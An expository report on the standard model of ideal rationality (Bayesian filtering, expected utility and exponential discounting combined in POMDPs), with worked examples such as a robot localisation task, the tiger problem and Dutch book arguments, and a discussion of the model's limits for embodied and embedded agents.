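# Bayesian Filtering, Expected Utility and Exponential Discounting as a Model of Ideal Rationality, and Its Limits for Embodied Agents

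## The three parts of the model and how they combine

Decision theorists usually model a perfectly rational agent in three parts. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of its surroundings and revises them by Bayes' rule after every observation. It ranks its options by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. And it multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ to the power t, where γ (gamma) is a constant between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Economists, statisticians and control engineers developed these parts for different purposes over some thirty years, but the parts combine into a single mathematical problem. This report calls the combination "the standard model".

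Many writers judge agents of every kind, from people and animals to robots and software, by the standard model or some part of it. The philosopher Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, quotes a popular machine-learning textbook that calls expected utility maximisation "the essence of what we mean by rational behavior". Others doubt that the model suits an agent with a body. Such an agent must eat or recharge, has to keep running the machinery it thinks with, and interacts with the world without a final step. Much of this dispute depends on the assumptions under which the three parts fit together, so judging it requires some detail about the model.

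### A robot that cannot quite tell where it is

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which brought methods from operations research into artificial intelligence, starts with the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot has a correct map, but its wheels and sensors are unreliable. When it tries to move to the next intersection, it sometimes stays put or goes too far, and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner or a T-junction for an L-junction.

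A *state* s describes the world at one moment, in as much detail as the task requires. For this robot, position and heading are enough. An *action* a is something the robot can do, such as turning left. An *observation* o is the sensor reading it gets after acting. Two probability tables link states, actions and observations. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. The robot's *history* is the full sequence of its actions and observations so far. It doesn't include states, because the robot never observes them directly.

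A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history, including those that never happen. Icard points out that an agent need not store its policy anywhere, because the policy is the full list of what the agent is disposed to do, if anything, after each history.

The simplest policies choose an action from the latest observation alone. A robot with such a policy does the same thing in every place that looks the same, and most places in an office building look alike. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness helps the robot escape the loops it tends to get stuck in, but that it needs memory to do really well. Remembering everything is impractical because the number of possible histories grows too quickly. With four actions and three possible observations, each step can go 12 ways, so there are about 62 billion possible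 histories after ten steps. The agent needs a summary that stays a fixed size as its history grows.

### The filter

The robot needs to track how probable each of its possible positions is, because a single best guess leaves out information that affects what it should do. A robot that is almost certain of its position and one that is lost may have the same best guess, but the lost one should go and read a sign on the wall. Adding a margin of error to the best guess isn't enough either. The robot may be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of a floor but unsure whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh, and a single range around one best guess can't describe that.

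The standard model therefore keeps a probability for every state. This distribution over the present hidden state, given the history, is the *belief state* b, and b(s) is the probability it gives to state s. Bayesian filtering computes each new belief state from the last one, the latest action and the latest observation. It works in two steps. The agent first predicts where its action will have taken it, before looking:

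b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Then it corrects the prediction by what it observes, giving more weight to the states in which that observation was likely:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) b̄(s′)

Written as one line, this is the filter equation:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent then divides each entry by the sum of all the entries, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. This sum is the probability the agent assigned to the observation before making it.

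An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows the arithmetic. A robot is in a small building with four squares in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and square 3 is the goal. The robot recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes the robot the opposite way with probability 0.1. If a wall blocks the movement, the robot stays where it is. At the start it gives probability one third to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. When it moves east, the prediction step changes the probabilities for the four squares to 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The robot does not see the goal, so the correction step sets the probability of square 3 to zero and scales up the rest, which gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the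 robot now believes it is probably at the eastern end.

The prediction step is easy to forget, but without it the robot's belief in this example would never change, since a plain view is equally likely from each of the three plain squares. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) attaches a filter of this kind to a language model, which then chooses actions from a belief state without access to the raw log. The paper reports that an earlier version of its algorithm omitted the prediction step, which made the belief wrong whenever actions changed the state.

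A correctly computed belief state b is a sufficient statistic for the history. Once the agent has b, further details of what it did or saw add no information about the present state. This requires that the tables T and O and the agent's initial belief be correct. The world must also have the *Markov property*, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.

Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the Bayesian filter is the only update rule that meets two requirements. The agent's summary of any history must be the correct distribution over present states, and the agent must compute each new summary from the old summary, the action and the observation, without consulting the earlier history. Any belief the agent can reach summarizes some history. Adding one more action and observation to that history determines the correct new summary, so every rule that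 meets both requirements must produce it.

The theorem is correct for beliefs that the agent can reach and observations to which it gave nonzero probability. Chattopadhayay and Halder also state that a rule which varies continuously with the old belief must agree with the filter on every belief, but their argument establishes this only for reachable beliefs and their limits. Reachable beliefs can be sparse. For example, if the agent in the tiger problem below starts from even odds, it can only ever hold beliefs from a widely spaced list. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent summarises the past by probabilities over hidden states. It shows how to keep those probabilities up to date, but gives no reason to choose them over another summary.

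### Expected utility and discounting

Beliefs alone do not move the robot. For that the model needs a measure of how good it is to take action a in state s, a number u(s, a). When the agent knows the state, it picks the action with the highest number. When it does not, it averages:

EU(a) = Σₛ b(s) u(s, a)

An agent that gives even odds to gaining 10 units of utility and losing 100 thus values the gamble at −45. Doubling all the utilities, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the ranking of such options, so utilities are meaningful only relative to one another and have no natural zero.

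The formula does not specify what the utilities measure, and Icard considers a range of interpretations. An engineer or a psychologist may stipulate the utilities for a task. They may also represent evolutionary fitness, pleasure, preferences that show in an agent's choices, or how good an outcome is objectively. The utilities are the agent's own on only some of these interpretations.

Expected utility ranks plans by their average utility and ignores how widely the possible utilities are spread around that average. Icard retells an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober about a bird whose nests each escape predators with probability 0.1. The bird can lay ten eggs in one nest or five in each of two. Either way, the expected number of surviving eggs is one, but the probability of losing every egg is 0.9 with one nest and 0.81 with two. If utility is the number of surviving eggs, the two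 plans have equal expected utility. A theorist who thinks two nests are better can keep the average and make utility rise less than proportionally with eggs, so that five surviving eggs are worth more than half as much as ten. Or the theorist can replace the average with a rule that is sensitive to spread. The standard model keeps the average and adjusts the utility function.

The robot's choices stretch over time, so it collects a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, one per step. Exponential discounting turns the stream into one number:

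r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.75, a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts as 4.2 now. With γ = 0.95, it counts as 8.6. If γ is below 1 and no single reward exceeds some fixed size, the discounted sum stays finite however long the stream runs, which is the reason engineers most often give for discounting. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discounted sum as the total undiscounted reward the agent should expect if the run had a 1 − γ chance of stopping after every step. On that reading, an agent with γ = 0.75 expects a run of four steps, and an agent with γ = 0.95 expects twenty. Economists have more often read γ as a measure of impatience. The mathematics is the same, but the choice of reading matters somewhat to whether discounting is rational, because allowing for the chance of being switched off is prudent and impatience may not be.

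### One problem, one equation

The *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, combines the three parts. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, the tables T and O, a reward R(s, a) for taking each action in each state, a discount factor γ and an initial belief. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

The filter makes this task more tractable. Since the belief state contains everything relevant in the history, it can be treated as the state of the world. The agent always knows its own belief, so the reformulated problem has no hidden state. After each action and observation, the filter equation gives the agent's next belief. The reward for taking action a while holding belief b is the expected reward, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

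Kaelbling and colleagues note that this last step might seem to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. They address this by assuming that the agent's tables are correct, so its beliefs match the true frequencies of the states and the reward it expects equals the reward it gets on average. If the tables are wrong, this equality is no longer guaranteed.

Let V(b) be the most discounted reward that the agent can expect from now on if its present belief is b. Then V satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

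V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief that the filter computes from b, a and o, and Pr(o | b, a) is the probability that the agent assigns to o before observing it. The equation defines the value of a belief in terms of the values of the beliefs that may follow it. For each action, the agent adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted expected value of its next belief, and it takes the action with the highest total. A policy that does this at every belief is optimal. Chattopadhayay and Halder include a proof that an agent can do as well using only its current belief as it can using its entire history.

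The equation has no separate term for curiosity or information, but an action that changes nothing in the world may still be the best one, because the beliefs it leads to are worth more than the present one. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, a 1973 paper by Smallwood and Sondik, shows that with finitely many steps left, the best achievable payoff is a convex, piecewise linear function of the belief. Because the function is convex, a more definite belief is worth, on average, at least as much as a vague one. Information by itself therefore never lowers the payoff that such an agent expects, although the act of observing can lower it by more than the information raises it.

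### Why the parts need one another

The filter, the utilities and the discount factor partly depend on one another, so one cannot freely replace any of them in isolation.

Consider an agent that has reached step t. Its total reward splits into two brackets:

(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁) + γᵗ(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

The first bracket holds the rewards the agent has already received. It is the same whatever the agent does next, so it does not affect the comparison between options. Neither does the factor γᵗ in front of the second bracket, which is positive and the same for every option. That leaves the future rewards, which depend on the past only through the present state of the world. The belief state already contains all the information the history provides about that state, so a belief about the present is enough for choosing well. This argument relies on rewards adding up. But a delivery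 robot that is rewarded only if it has visited every floor must remember which floors it has visited, even when it knows exactly where it is. Including the visited floors in the state solves this but increases the number of states.

Because γ is constant, the weights inside the second bracket are 1, γ, γ² and so on, as they were at step 0. An agent at step 500 therefore faces the same problem as an agent at step 0 with the same belief, and one function V serves for both. Suppose the weights were instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step of delay would halve a reward, while the step from nine to ten would cut it by only about a tenth. An agent that kept counting delay from its starting date would need a new value function at every step. An agent that restarted the count at every step could keep using the same weights, but it could disagree with plans it had made earlier.

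There must also be no fixed last step. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that an agent generally acts very differently on its final move than when it has many moves left, but that with discounting over an unlimited future, the expected time remaining is always the same, so the agent never has a reason to change its rule.

Finally, expected utility makes use of the agent's degrees of belief. The standard model averages the utilities of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so any change in probability can affect a decision. An agent that judged each plan by its worst possible outcome would need to know only which states were still possible. It would choose the same plan whether it gave a state probability 0.03 or 0.6, so most of the filter's computation would be unnecessary.

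### The tiger behind the door

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate all this with a small problem that has since become a standard test case. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1. It then hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and behind the wrong door otherwise. In their version, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. In the simpler version used here, the game ends when the agent opens a door.

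At first the agent gives each door a 0.5 probability of hiding the tiger, so opening either one has an expected value of −45. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the correction raises the probability of "left" to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, still an expected loss. A second sound from the left raises the probability to 0.970 and the value of opening to about 6.7. A third raises them to 0.9945 and about 9.4. A sound from the right cancels one from the left, so the agent's belief depends only on the *lead*, the number of sounds from one side minus the number from the other.

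At a lead of two, whether it is better to open a door or keep listening depends on γ and can be calculated with the Bellman equation. The table gives the value of opening the door that seems safe and the value of listening once more and then acting optimally.

| Lead | Probability of the likelier side | Open now | Listen, γ = 0.75 | Listen, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45.00 | 1.22 | 3.77 |
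| 1 | 0.850 | −6.50 | 2.97 | 5.02 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 5.22 | 7.22 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 9.40 | 6.05 | 8.01 |

At a lead of two, opening has an expected value of 6.68. With γ = 0.75, listening again has an expected value of 5.22, so the agent opens. With γ = 0.95, that value rises to 7.22, so the agent listens again and opens at a lead of three.

The entry of 7.22 illustrates the equation. At a lead of two, the next sound will agree with the earlier ones with probability 0.829. If it does, the agent reaches a lead of three and opens, which is worth 9.40. If not, the agent falls back to a lead of one, which is worth 5.02. The weighted average of these values is 8.65. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 8.22, and subtracting the cost of listening gives 7.22.

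An impatient agent with γ = 0.75 should open at a lead of two. Listening again could at best bring certainty, which is worth 10. Discounted by one step, that is 7.5, and subtracting 1 for listening leaves 6.5. Opening at once is worth 6.68, so no sound could be informative enough to justify the delay. Similarly, no agent, however patient, should wait for a lead of four. Even with no discounting, listening at a lead of three could bring at most 9, while opening brings 9.4. The best lead to wait for rises from two to three at a γ of about 0.90.

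So two agents with identical beliefs and utilities act differently, and each acts optimally given its own discount factor. Besides expressing an agent's attitude to later rewards, the discount factor here governs how much evidence the agent gathers before it risks opening a door. A fixed deadline would also matter. If the patient agent at a lead of two learned that this was its last move, it would open the door, even though its belief about the tiger had not changed.

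An agent can also behave this way without storing probabilities or applying Bayes' rule. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best plan for their repeating version of the problem is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. A device with a small counter can follow this plan and act exactly as the full calculation recommends. When they lower the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rises to five, so the counter must be larger. They add that the size of a problem sets no general limit on how much memory such a device may need. A belief state is always enough for acting optimally, but in a given problem the agent may need much less.

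### Where the parts came from

No one designed the standard model as a whole. The discounted sum goes back to a 1937 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson's aim was to measure how much a person's utility rises with income, not to study discounting. He planned to infer this from how the person spreads spending over time, which required assuming a rule for how people weigh utilities at different dates. He chose to multiply the utility at date t by e^(−πt), where π is a constant discount rate. For whole steps, this is the same as multiplying by γ^t. He noted that the equations held only for someone who decides at the beginning of the period how to spend over all of it.

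John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its modern foundation in 1944. They showed that anyone whose choices between gambles with known probabilities obey a few axioms acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from choices. Bellman's 1957 book supplied the recursive treatment of decisions in sequence. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published the Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object by predicting and correcting, as above. It assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve, so it doesn't cover the robot that is uncertain which of two floors it is on.

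Researchers in control theory combined the three parts. Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) studied how to control a process whose state is not fully observable. Icard credits it with the result that belief states can serve as the states of an ordinary decision problem. Sondik extended the method to an infinite, discounted future in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). By then the model of ideal rationality had all its parts, including a discounting formula originally introduced as an aid to measurement.

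### Bodies, boundaries and what the model takes for granted

Some critics of the model focus on embodied agents and others on embedded agents. An *embodied* agent senses and acts through a body that has limits and needs and uses resources. An *embedded* agent is part of the world it models and runs on that world's processes. The office robot is embodied because its wheels slip and its battery runs down. It is also embedded because its processor is an object in the building. The processor can overheat or drain the battery by computing, and somebody with a screwdriver can alter it.

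A model can represent an agent's body without representing the agent as embedded in its environment. An ordinary POMDP can describe much of a robot's body by including the battery level in the state and a small negative reward for every metre travelled, but it still leaves out the calculation that selects the robot's actions. A share-trading program has no body in any interesting sense, but it is embedded because it runs on a server in the same world as the markets it predicts, and its own trades and those of its copies move the prices. Every physical agent is embedded, but theories differ over whether a model of rational action may ignore this.

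The standard model draws a fixed boundary between agent and environment. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) defines an autonomous system as anything with an inside, an outside and an interface between the two, with examples ranging from calculators to human cells. The agent and environment take turns, with the agent sending actions across the interface and the environment sending observations, and nothing else crosses it. In a POMDP, the environment cannot change the agent's filter, and the agent cannot wear out.

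The list of states is fixed too. Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model" of how the world works. However, an agent that does not know the table T can treat it as part of the hidden state. In Icard's construction, each state becomes a pair, made up of a candidate table and a position in the world, and the ordinary filter learns which table is right while it tracks the position. But someone has to supply the candidate tables. If builders put up a wall that none of the tables accounts for, the robot may make an observation to which it had given probability zero, and the filter equation then requires dividing zero by zero. In that case, Chattopadhayay and Halder's program falls back on an arbitrary convention and flags the event for a human operator.

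The utilities also come from outside the agent. R is part of the specification, like the number of doors, and the agent neither chooses nor revises it. This suits an engineer who wants parcels delivered. It is less clear what plays the part of R for an organism, whose needs change with the condition of its body and which has no designer to specify them.

Finally, the model does not penalize computation. The tiger agent loses 1 unit of reward each time it listens, but nothing for working out whether listening is worthwhile. Icard describes traditional decision theory as the theory in which the resources an agent uses internally are "idealized away", and here the ideal is far from anything one could build. Finding the best policy for a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited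 time. When the number of steps is infinite, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. In 2010, Ortega argued that a well-understood theory of optimal agents had failed to produce complex autonomous systems in practice because it required too much computation. He also noted that spiders build webs and bees find their way home with very limited computing resources.

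## The case that any consistent agent fits the model

Defenders of the standard model argue that if it can't describe an agent's choices, the agent is inconsistent and somewhere working against itself. It may pay for a trade and later pay again to undo it, or make a plan that it will want to abandon. Defenders rarely claim that anyone could carry out the model's calculations in full. They argue for each part of the model separately, deriving the mathematics from conditions on the agent's preferences.

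### Utility from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about an agent that chooses between gambles with known probabilities, where a guaranteed outcome counts as a gamble with one possible outcome. The theorem rests on four axioms, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains using examples with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

*Completeness* requires that for any two gambles A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. An agent offered an apple or a banana may find them equally good, but it must be able to compare them.

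*Transitivity* requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Suppose an agent preferred an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple. Starting with the banana, it would pay a cent to swap it for the apple, another cent to swap the apple for the chocolate, and a third to get its banana back. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards.

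*Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, suppose two coins have the same bias and both give chocolate on tails, but on heads the first gives an apple and the second gives a banana. An agent that prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, whatever the bias, because the coins differ only in what they give on heads.

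*Continuity* requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, the agent must be indifferent between having the banana and tossing a suitably biased coin for the other two. Someone who would refuse any chance of death, however small, for any amount of money breaks this axiom, but people accept a small chance of death to save money when they drive across town for a bargain.

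An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The proof builds this function from the gambles that the agent finds exactly as good as each outcome. The best outcome, here the apple, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, the chocolate, gets 0. If the agent is indifferent between the banana and a 0.7 chance of the apple (with chocolate otherwise), the banana gets 0.7. In a fair toss between the banana and the chocolate, independence lets us replace the banana with that equally good gamble, so the toss becomes a 0.35 chance of the apple. The toss's expected utility is also 0.35, the average of 0.7 and 0. Every gamble reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance. The averaging therefore comes from independence,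 and the agent doesn't need to compute any averages.

The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but no one tells the office robot how likely it is to be on the fourth floor. Savage's theorem also derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences. The agent chooses between *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If it would rather bet on being on the fourth floor than on the seventh, for the same prize, it treats the fourth as more likely. Further axioms ensure that these comparisons do not depend on the prize and are fine enough to yield exact probabilities, but they require the agent to rank an enormous set of acts.

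Savage's counterpart to independence is the *sure-thing principle*, or P2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent's choice between them must depend only on the other states. *Conditional preferences and updating* (Wang, 2003) describes the resulting agent as one whose preferences fit expected utility with a subjective probability measure, and who revises that measure by Bayes' rule. This revision also relies heavily on the sure-thing principle. When the agent learns that some states are ruled out, the principle lets it compare acts on the remaining states and ignore the outcomes they would have had in the others.

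### Bets against an agent that updates differently

Other arguments try to justify Bayes' rule directly. The oldest uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent considers individually fair but that together lose the agent money whatever happens. David Lewis devised the version for changes of belief, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

The following example uses numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/5 to the barometer falling tonight, 1/5 to a storm tomorrow and 1/10 to both. Its conditional probability for a storm, given that the barometer falls, is 1/2. By Bayes' rule, that should be its new probability if it sees the barometer fall. Suppose it plans to adopt 0.4 instead.

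A bookmaker who knows this plan, and nothing about the weather that the agent does not know, can proceed as follows.

1. Tonight the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for $50. If the barometer falls, the ticket pays $100 if there is a storm and nothing if there isn't. If the barometer does not fall, the agent gets its $50 back. The agent considers this fair, because 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 50.
2. The bookmaker also sells the agent, for $2, a bet that pays $10 if the barometer falls. This is fair too, because 0.2 × 10 = 2.
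3. If the barometer falls, the agent's probability for a storm becomes 0.4. It now values the ticket at $40, and the bookmaker buys it back for that.

The agent has paid $52. It receives $50 if the barometer falls and its $50 refund if it does not, so it loses $2 either way. If the agent had planned to move to 0.6, the bookmaker would have bought the ticket from it tonight for $50 and, if the barometer fell, sold it back for $60. With the $2 bet unchanged, the agent would again lose $2 either way. The agent avoids a sure loss only if it plans to move to 0.5.

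An agent can be immune to such a book and still be badly wrong about the weather, since the bets test only whether its later probabilities agree with its earlier ones. The bookmaker also has to know in advance how the agent plans to update, so it can't design the bets for an agent with no fixed rule. More seriously, arguments of this type may justify too much. Philosophers have used one to defend the *Reflection Principle*, the principle that an agent should trust its future probabilities now. But someone who expects to be drunk at midnight and overconfident about driving home shouldn't adopt that confidence in the afternoon. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the good arguments from the bad, but Anna Mahtani argues in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that it sets the standard of coherence too high and misjudges some cases of self-doubt. If she is right, the case for Bayes' rule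 should not rest on Dutch book arguments alone.

### Updating for better decisions and for accuracy

An argument by Peter Brown from 1976, which *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out in a few lines, needs no bookmaker. Before the agent observes anything, it considers which rule to use for turning observations into actions. Let a*ₒ be the action with the highest expected utility after updating on observation o by Bayes' rule, and let aₒ be the action that some rival rule would choose. By definition,

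Σₛ P(s | o) u(a*ₒ, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | o) u(aₒ, s)

Multiplying both sides by P(o) and adding up over all observations gives

Σₒ Σₛ P(s, o) u(a*ₒ, s) ≥ Σₒ Σₛ P(s, o) u(aₒ, s)

The left side is the utility the agent now expects from planning to use Bayes' rule, and the right side is the utility it expects from planning to use the rival. So the agent expects no rival to do better than Bayes' rule, and it expects a rival to do strictly worse if it leads to an inferior action after any observation the agent considers possible.

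In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) use the same reasoning but replace practical payoffs with *epistemic utility*, a score for how good it is to hold given probabilities in a given state of the world. Their theorem requires the score to be *strictly proper*, meaning that any agent expects its own probabilities to score better than all others.

The squared error, known as the Brier score, has this property. Take the tiger problem, where the agent starts from even odds and hears the tiger on the left. If it moves its probability for "left" to p, its penalty is (1 − p)² if the tiger is on the left and p² if it is on the right. Given what the agent knows about its hearing, the expected penalty is

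0.85 (1 − p)² + 0.15 p²

The expected penalty is 0.1275 at the Bayesian answer of p = 0.85. A credulous agent that jumps to 0.95 expects a penalty of 0.1375, and a cautious one that stops at 0.70 expects 0.15. Greaves and Wallace prove that, for any strictly proper score, the plans with the best expected score are exactly those that follow Bayes' rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) lists the theorem's conditions. The agent must learn something with certainty, and what it learns must be true and come from a list of mutually exclusive possibilities that the agent can specify in advance. A POMDP satisfies all of these by construction. The robot's sensor may mistake a corridor for a corner, but the robot is certain that the reading was "corner", and the table O accounts for the errors. The filter's other step, prediction, needs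 no separate defence, because an agent that accepts the table T need only apply the probability calculus to work out where its action has taken it.

The proof also assumes that the agent judges updating plans by their expected score. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow replaced this assumption with a rule by Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and the argument then favoured a different way of updating. So an agent that rejects expected utility has less reason to accept the filter. A later proof by Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, which Michael Nielsen improved, does not need this assumption if the scores are also additive and continuous. It shows that if an agent's starting probabilities and updating plan do not fit together by Bayes' rule, some other pair has a better total score in every possible state of the world. Even an extremely cautious agent therefore has reason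 to avoid the original pair.

### Plans that survive new information

Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, connect updating to planning. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it still prefers its original plan when it reaches each later decision. In Wang's statement of their result, a dynamically consistent agent that satisfies the rest of Savage's axioms must update by Bayes' rule, with or without the sure-thing principle.

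Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, uses an urn to show how an agent that violates the sure-thing principle runs into problems. Thirty of the urn's 90 balls are amber, and the other 60 are blue and green in an unknown proportion. The agent judges each option by its expected payoff under the mix least favourable to that option, without settling on probabilities for blue and green.

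The agent first chooses between a payoff of 1 if the ball is amber and a payoff of 1 if it is blue. Amber is worth 1/3, while blue may be worth nothing because there may be no blue balls, so the agent picks amber. Both options then gain a payoff of 1 for green. "Amber or green" is still worth only 1/3 in the worst case, but "blue or green" is worth 2/3 under any mix, so the agent switches to "blue or green". Both options gained the same payoff, so the switch breaks the sure-thing principle. Many people choose this way, as Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961.

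Siniscalchi then adds a second step, in which the agent first learns whether the ball is green. If it is, the agent gets 1. If it isn't, the agent must bet on amber or blue. At the start, the best plan is to bet on blue, which has a value of 2/3. But once the agent learns that the ball is not green, the worst-case chance of amber is 1/3 and the worst-case chance of blue is zero. The agent therefore bets on amber, a plan it valued at only 1/3 at the start.

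An agent that foresees this can partly protect itself. Suppose it also has a safe option that pays 1/2 if the ball is amber or blue and 1 if it is green. The worst-case value of this option is 1/2. An agent that knows it will not stick to blue takes the safe option, even though it ranks the plan of sticking to blue higher.

An expected-utility agent with any fixed probabilities for the three colours avoids the problem. Its choice between amber and blue depends only on which it thinks more likely, before and after it hears that the ball isn't green.

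### Why the discount might be exponential

Let D(t) be the weight an agent gives to a reward after a delay of t steps, with D(0) = 1. Suppose that it restarts the count at every step, so that delay always means delay from now. It compares a reward x at step s with a reward y at step s + t. At the start it compares D(s)x with D(s + t)y. When step s arrives, it compares x with D(t)y. If the two comparisons are to agree for all x and y, the ratio of the weights must be the same both times, so D(s + t)/D(s) = D(t), or

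D(t + s) = D(t) D(s)

Setting s = 1 gives D(2) = D(1)², then D(3) = D(1)³, and so on. If we write γ for D(1), the weight D(t) is γᵗ. Robert Strotz reached this conclusion in 1955. The equation doesn't imply that γ is below 1, which is a further assumption about the agent.

If an agent measures delay from the present at every step, any non-exponential discount weights will reverse its preference in some choice. An example is D(t) = 1/(1 + t) with a choice between 70 on day 7 and 80 on day 8. The table compares this rule with two others.

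| Weight | Seen from | 70 on day 7 | 80 on day 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + delay) | day 0 | 8.75 | 8.89 |
| 1/(1 + delay) | day 7 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.9 to the power of the delay | day 0 | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| 0.9 to the power of the delay | day 7 | 70 | 72 |
| 1/(1 + date) | day 0 | 8.75 | 8.89 |
| 1/(1 + date) | day 7 | 8.75 | 8.89 |

Under the first rule, the agent prefers the 80 on day 0 but the 70 on day 7. A trader can exploit this reversal. If the agent starts with a claim to the 70, it will pay a little on day 0 to swap that claim for the 80, then pay again on day 7 to swap back.

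The losses can be much larger than a trader's fees. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next, and ignores all later ones. At each step it can collect a reward and finish, or wait, and the reward on offer grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At the first step the agent prefers to wait for 2/3, but at the second it prefers to wait for 3/4, and it goes on waiting forever and receives nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and collects 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that if an agent's weights change only slightly from one step to the next, it loses correspondingly little value through changing its plans, so rounding errors will cause an exponential discounter only small losses.

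But the last two rows of the table point to a gap in the argument. There the agent attaches its weights to calendar dates, so day 7 always has a weight of 1/8 and day 8 a weight of 1/9, however near those days are. The same numbers caused the reversal in the first row, but this agent never changes its mind. Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem covers every case of this kind. It lets an agent use a different list of weights at each step, and shows that the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when each list is a multiple of the first over the remaining dates. One example is an agent that expects to be scrapped on a known date, counts every reward before then equally and ignores every reward after it.

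So time consistency does not imply exponential discounting. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows what else the argument needs by distinguishing time consistency from two other properties. Preferences are *stationary* if delaying both of two options by the same amount never changes their ranking. They are *time invariant* if the agent's ranking of options at given distances from the present is the same every day. Any two of these three properties imply the third. The agent with weights fixed to dates is time consistent but neither stationary nor time invariant. The agent that uses 1/(1 + delay) is time invariant but neither stationary nor time consistent. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 today and γ = 0.8 tomorrow is stationary on each day but not time consistent, because tomorrow it will switch from the 80 to the 70.

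Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that stationarity, together with some simple postulates such as continuity, implies impatience for broad classes of infinite consumption programmes. On this account, the impatience of an agent with an endless future follows from the structure of its preferences and need not come from its temperament. Epstein (1983) extended the approach to gambles by adding a stationarity postulate to von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework.

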